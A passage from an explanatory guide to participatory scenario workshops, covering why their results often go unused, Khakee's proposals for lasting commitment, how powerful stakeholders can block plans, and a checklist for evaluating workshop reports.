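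### Why nobody acts on the results

A scenario is easy to drop when nobody takes responsibility for it. Cairns and Wright worked on a project in north-west Tasmania that had the right participants, political support and good facilitation. The participants trusted the process, and the project threatened no vested interests. But no person or organisation championed the results, and there was no obvious next step. The team described it as a case of limited success. The lack of any threat may have been part of the problem, since a plan that requires nobody to give anything up may also not change much.

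Funding usually ends with the project. In about half of the 23 projects that Oteros-Rozas and colleagues reviewed, a lack of time, staff or funds made monitoring impossible. The Mediterranean project's grant ended in 2003, about a year after the Rabat workshop, so checking on the results in 2007 would have needed new money. Organisers can reserve part of the budget at the start for two later meetings and a few hours of someone's time each month. This may mean holding one workshop fewer, which is reasonable if nobody would otherwise look at the results again.

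A workshop's results also need a decision to feed into. Cairns and Wright cite earlier research in which scenarios had little influence because existing planning cycles offered no immediate chance to change strategy. VISION 2020, a visioning project for the Atlanta region in the United States, used $4.4 million in resources. It was very effective at bringing people together over regional issues, but its list of action initiatives led to few clear immediate results. The organisers had set objectives for the process rather than for its outcomes, and they required consensus but had no way to get people to compromise. The project did well if judged by the relations it built, but not if judged by the results a taxpayer might have expected, such as less traffic.

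The people behind Mont Fleur had no single decision to influence, so they tried to reach as many people as possible instead. They distributed 20,000 copies of the full report and 2,000 of a video, ran more than 100 workshops, and placed inserts in newspapers with two million readers. At the bay, a public meeting and a page in the local paper would be a modest equivalent. Figures like these measure effort, but an evaluator still has to find out whether anyone changed a plan.

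### Khakee's proposals for lasting commitment

Khakee argues that commitment has to grow during the workshop, because people will later need the relations and knowledge they build there to act. He makes 13 proposals, ten of them about maintaining this "institutional capital". The examples in the table apply the proposals to the bay.

| Purpose | What Khakee proposes | Example at the bay |
|---|---|---|
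| Intellectual capital, or shared knowledge (four proposals) | Use many kinds of knowledge, accept different ways of justifying ideas, connect scientists' knowledge with everyday experience, and stay open to new information | The engineer and the fishermen compare their records of when the shellfish beds closed |
| Social capital, or trust and contacts (three) | Keep the range of contacts wide, link the networks, and support whatever holds them together | The cleaners' lift-sharing group gets a seat at the hotel association's meetings on housing |
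| Political capital, or the ability to act together (three) | Choose carefully which issues to mobilise around, develop ways of building agreement and partnerships, and support the people who do this work | Everyone campaigns first for the register of empty flats |
| Action after the workshop (three) | Follow up ideas, check that new measures fit the scenarios, and keep supporting new ideas, networks and the capacity to mobilise | A yearly meeting goes through the list of actions |

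Khakee warns that failing to follow up may eventually discredit scenario work altogether. People who gave up a weekend and heard nothing more will be harder to recruit next time, and so will their neighbours.

There is also some evidence that follow-up causes learning. ASSAR, a research project on climate adaptation in dry regions, evaluated one of its scenario exercises and found that follow-up activities with a wide range of stakeholders can make extensive learning and new social networks possible. This is a single case, and the evaluators had run the exercise themselves.

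The proposals are sensible but general. Khakee gives no dates or sums of money for them, and an organiser could claim to have followed most of them without anything happening. They are much easier to check when someone is responsible for each one, as in the chains of obstacles and actions.

### Whether powerful actors will allow it

Cairns and Wright argue that a group of people who are normally far from decisions may learn, agree and follow up carefully after a workshop, and still fail because someone more powerful objects. Most plans need land, money or permission that somebody else controls. If that person stands to lose from the plan, they can refuse, delay, do nothing, or support it in public while working against it in private. Agreement among the less powerful participants is therefore weak evidence that the plan will go ahead.

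Better arguments may not help people with little power. Cairns and Wright draw on Bent Flyvbjerg, who followed an urban renewal project in Denmark for more than a decade. He found that those involved presented their positions as rational when they were often justifying what people with power had already settled. At the bay, a developer could commission a study and use it to dismiss winter flats as unrealistic, while the cleaner can't afford a study of her own.

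One reply is to bring powerful people into the workshop. Cairns and Wright want the most senior representatives available, because a junior delegate's promise may not bind the organisation. They also recommend charting everyone's power and interest. Powerful people who take little interest need particular attention, since a bold plan may turn them into opponents. For example, the developer may ignore the bay until someone proposes fewer building permits, and then oppose the plan.

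Inviting powerful stakeholders is risky because, as Hamann and colleagues warn, a workshop that doesn't counter differences in power can entrench them. But in eight of the 23 reviewed projects, researchers reported that powerful stakeholders or decision-makers were missing or poorly represented, and that this damaged the credibility of the process.

If powerful people won't come to the workshop, others can play them. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested how well students could predict the outcomes of real conflicts, such as a nurses' pay dispute. Students who only thought about each side's position did little better than chance. Cairns and Wright report that students who acted out the roles together were right 90% of the time, but Green and Armstrong report 60% in their own summary, compared with 28% for guessing. Acting out a meeting with the developer is still worth an hour, as long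 as the group treats the result as a warning rather than a forecast.

The other reply is to build the group's own capacity. Robin Bourgeois and colleagues worked with farming communities in India, Indonesia and the Philippines that developed their own scenarios and then took local action. When the team published its account in 2017, it was too early to tell whether the local organisations had become influential. This approach suits actions that people can carry out themselves, such as sharing lifts. A group can't pass a law itself, but being organised makes its request for one harder to ignore.

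The weakest part of Cairns and Wright's case is their belief that lasting improvement requires stable relations of power, mutual respect and no confrontation. Relations can be stable because one side always wins, and a landlord who never faces opposition has little reason to negotiate. Their model is also conceptual, and no trial shows that it works. For a group like the cleaners, it seems better to organise first and then take a specific request to the people in power, with the option of going to the newspaper if they refuse.

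### A checklist for reading a report of a finished workshop

1. Which of the four results do the organisers claim, and did they choose it before the workshop?
2. Who did the evaluation, and had that person also run the workshop?
3. What did participants know, or think of each other, beforehand?
4. How many of the people who started answered the last questionnaire?
5. What happened over the same period to similar people or places without a workshop?
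6. Which dated decision contains an idea from the scenarios, and did the idea appear in earlier drafts?
7. Who owned each action, what money did they have, and who checked on them?
8. Who could have blocked the plan, and what did they do?
9. How long after the workshop did anyone last look?
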